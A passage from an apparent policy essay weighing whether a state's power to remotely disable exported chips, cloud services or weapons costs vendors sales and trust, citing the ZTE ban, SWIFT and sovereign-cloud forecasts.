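The reaction to Snowden's disclosures is also an imperfect guide to how customers would react to disabling. A company may never notice that the NSA has copied its data, but it will notice at once if its servers stop. Farrell and Newman also describe how Washington tried to reassure allies with legal reforms and a presidential directive. Customers might have reacted more strongly to a power that could halt their business, or to a government that made no such effort.

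### Buyers who complain and keep buying

Defenders of a disabling power can reply that buyers of scarce hardware complain but still buy it. Most governments with F-35s on order kept their orders, and prices in China suggest strong demand for Nvidia's chips despite the official warnings. Cloud companies are also still expanding. S&P Global's *Hyperscalers continue global data center expansion despite geopolitical tensions* (2026) reports that six large providers, five of them American, increased their number of cloud regions by 7% in 2025, almost double the pace of 2024, though protests in Europe and Latin America delayed some projects.

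Finance provides a longer test of whether lost trust cancels leverage. After Western governments threatened to cut Russia off from SWIFT, President Putin warned in 2014 that the Americans were "cutting the branch they are sitting on", because other countries would build their own payment systems. Putin had an obvious interest in saying so. Clayton and colleagues estimate that the United States and its partners still control more than 80% or 90% of the international financial services that many countries use. A bank that left these services on its own would find few other banks to deal with.

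One reply is that the loss comes later, when rivals mature. Farrell and Newman argue that states stay in a network only while they gain more from it than they lose. In 2018 the United States cut the Chinese telecoms company ZTE off from American suppliers, and Beijing appears to have rethought its reliance on foreign chips in response. Chinese companies could not replace those chips that year, so sales figures at the time would not have shown the most important effect. Farrell and Newman expect the greatest danger to American power to come from allies in Western Europe, which have the means to build alternatives but have so far seen little need.

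European customers may now be changing their minds about global cloud providers. The research firm Gartner (2026) forecast that worldwide spending on sovereign cloud infrastructure, which keeps data and operations under local control, would reach $80 billion in 2026. It expected the trend to move 20% of current workloads from global to local providers. ITIF's high forecast was that providers would lose about the same share of their foreign business a decade earlier. Gartner's figures are also only forecasts, and the earlier forecasts are a reason for caution.

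Leverage would shrink even more slowly than sales. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a good rival appears and 40% of a vendor's buyers decide to move to it, each replacing a fifth of its hardware a year. The vendor loses 40% of its new orders at once, but the amount of hardware it can disable falls by only 8% after one year and 16% after two. In the earlier example with *q* = 0.8, the switch would become a net loss during the second year.

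Saying that vendors will lose sales later can also excuse a prediction that never comes true. European cloud companies had a motive to build substitutes and more than a decade to do it, but they still lost market share. Chinese chipmakers have a better chance, because Beijing's import limits guarantee them customers while their chips are still inferior. Vendors are therefore most likely to suffer a delayed loss where a government is willing to pay for substitutes long before they are good.

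The sooner the holder of a remote off-switch expects to need it, the less it should worry about losses that come much later. A Dutch government preparing for a possible invasion of Taiwan within five years could reasonably accept a smaller market for ASML in fifteen years. People who expect dangerous AI soon can make the same case for an off-switch in AI chips, but they need it to cover nearly every chip, and chips already sold without one will still be running.
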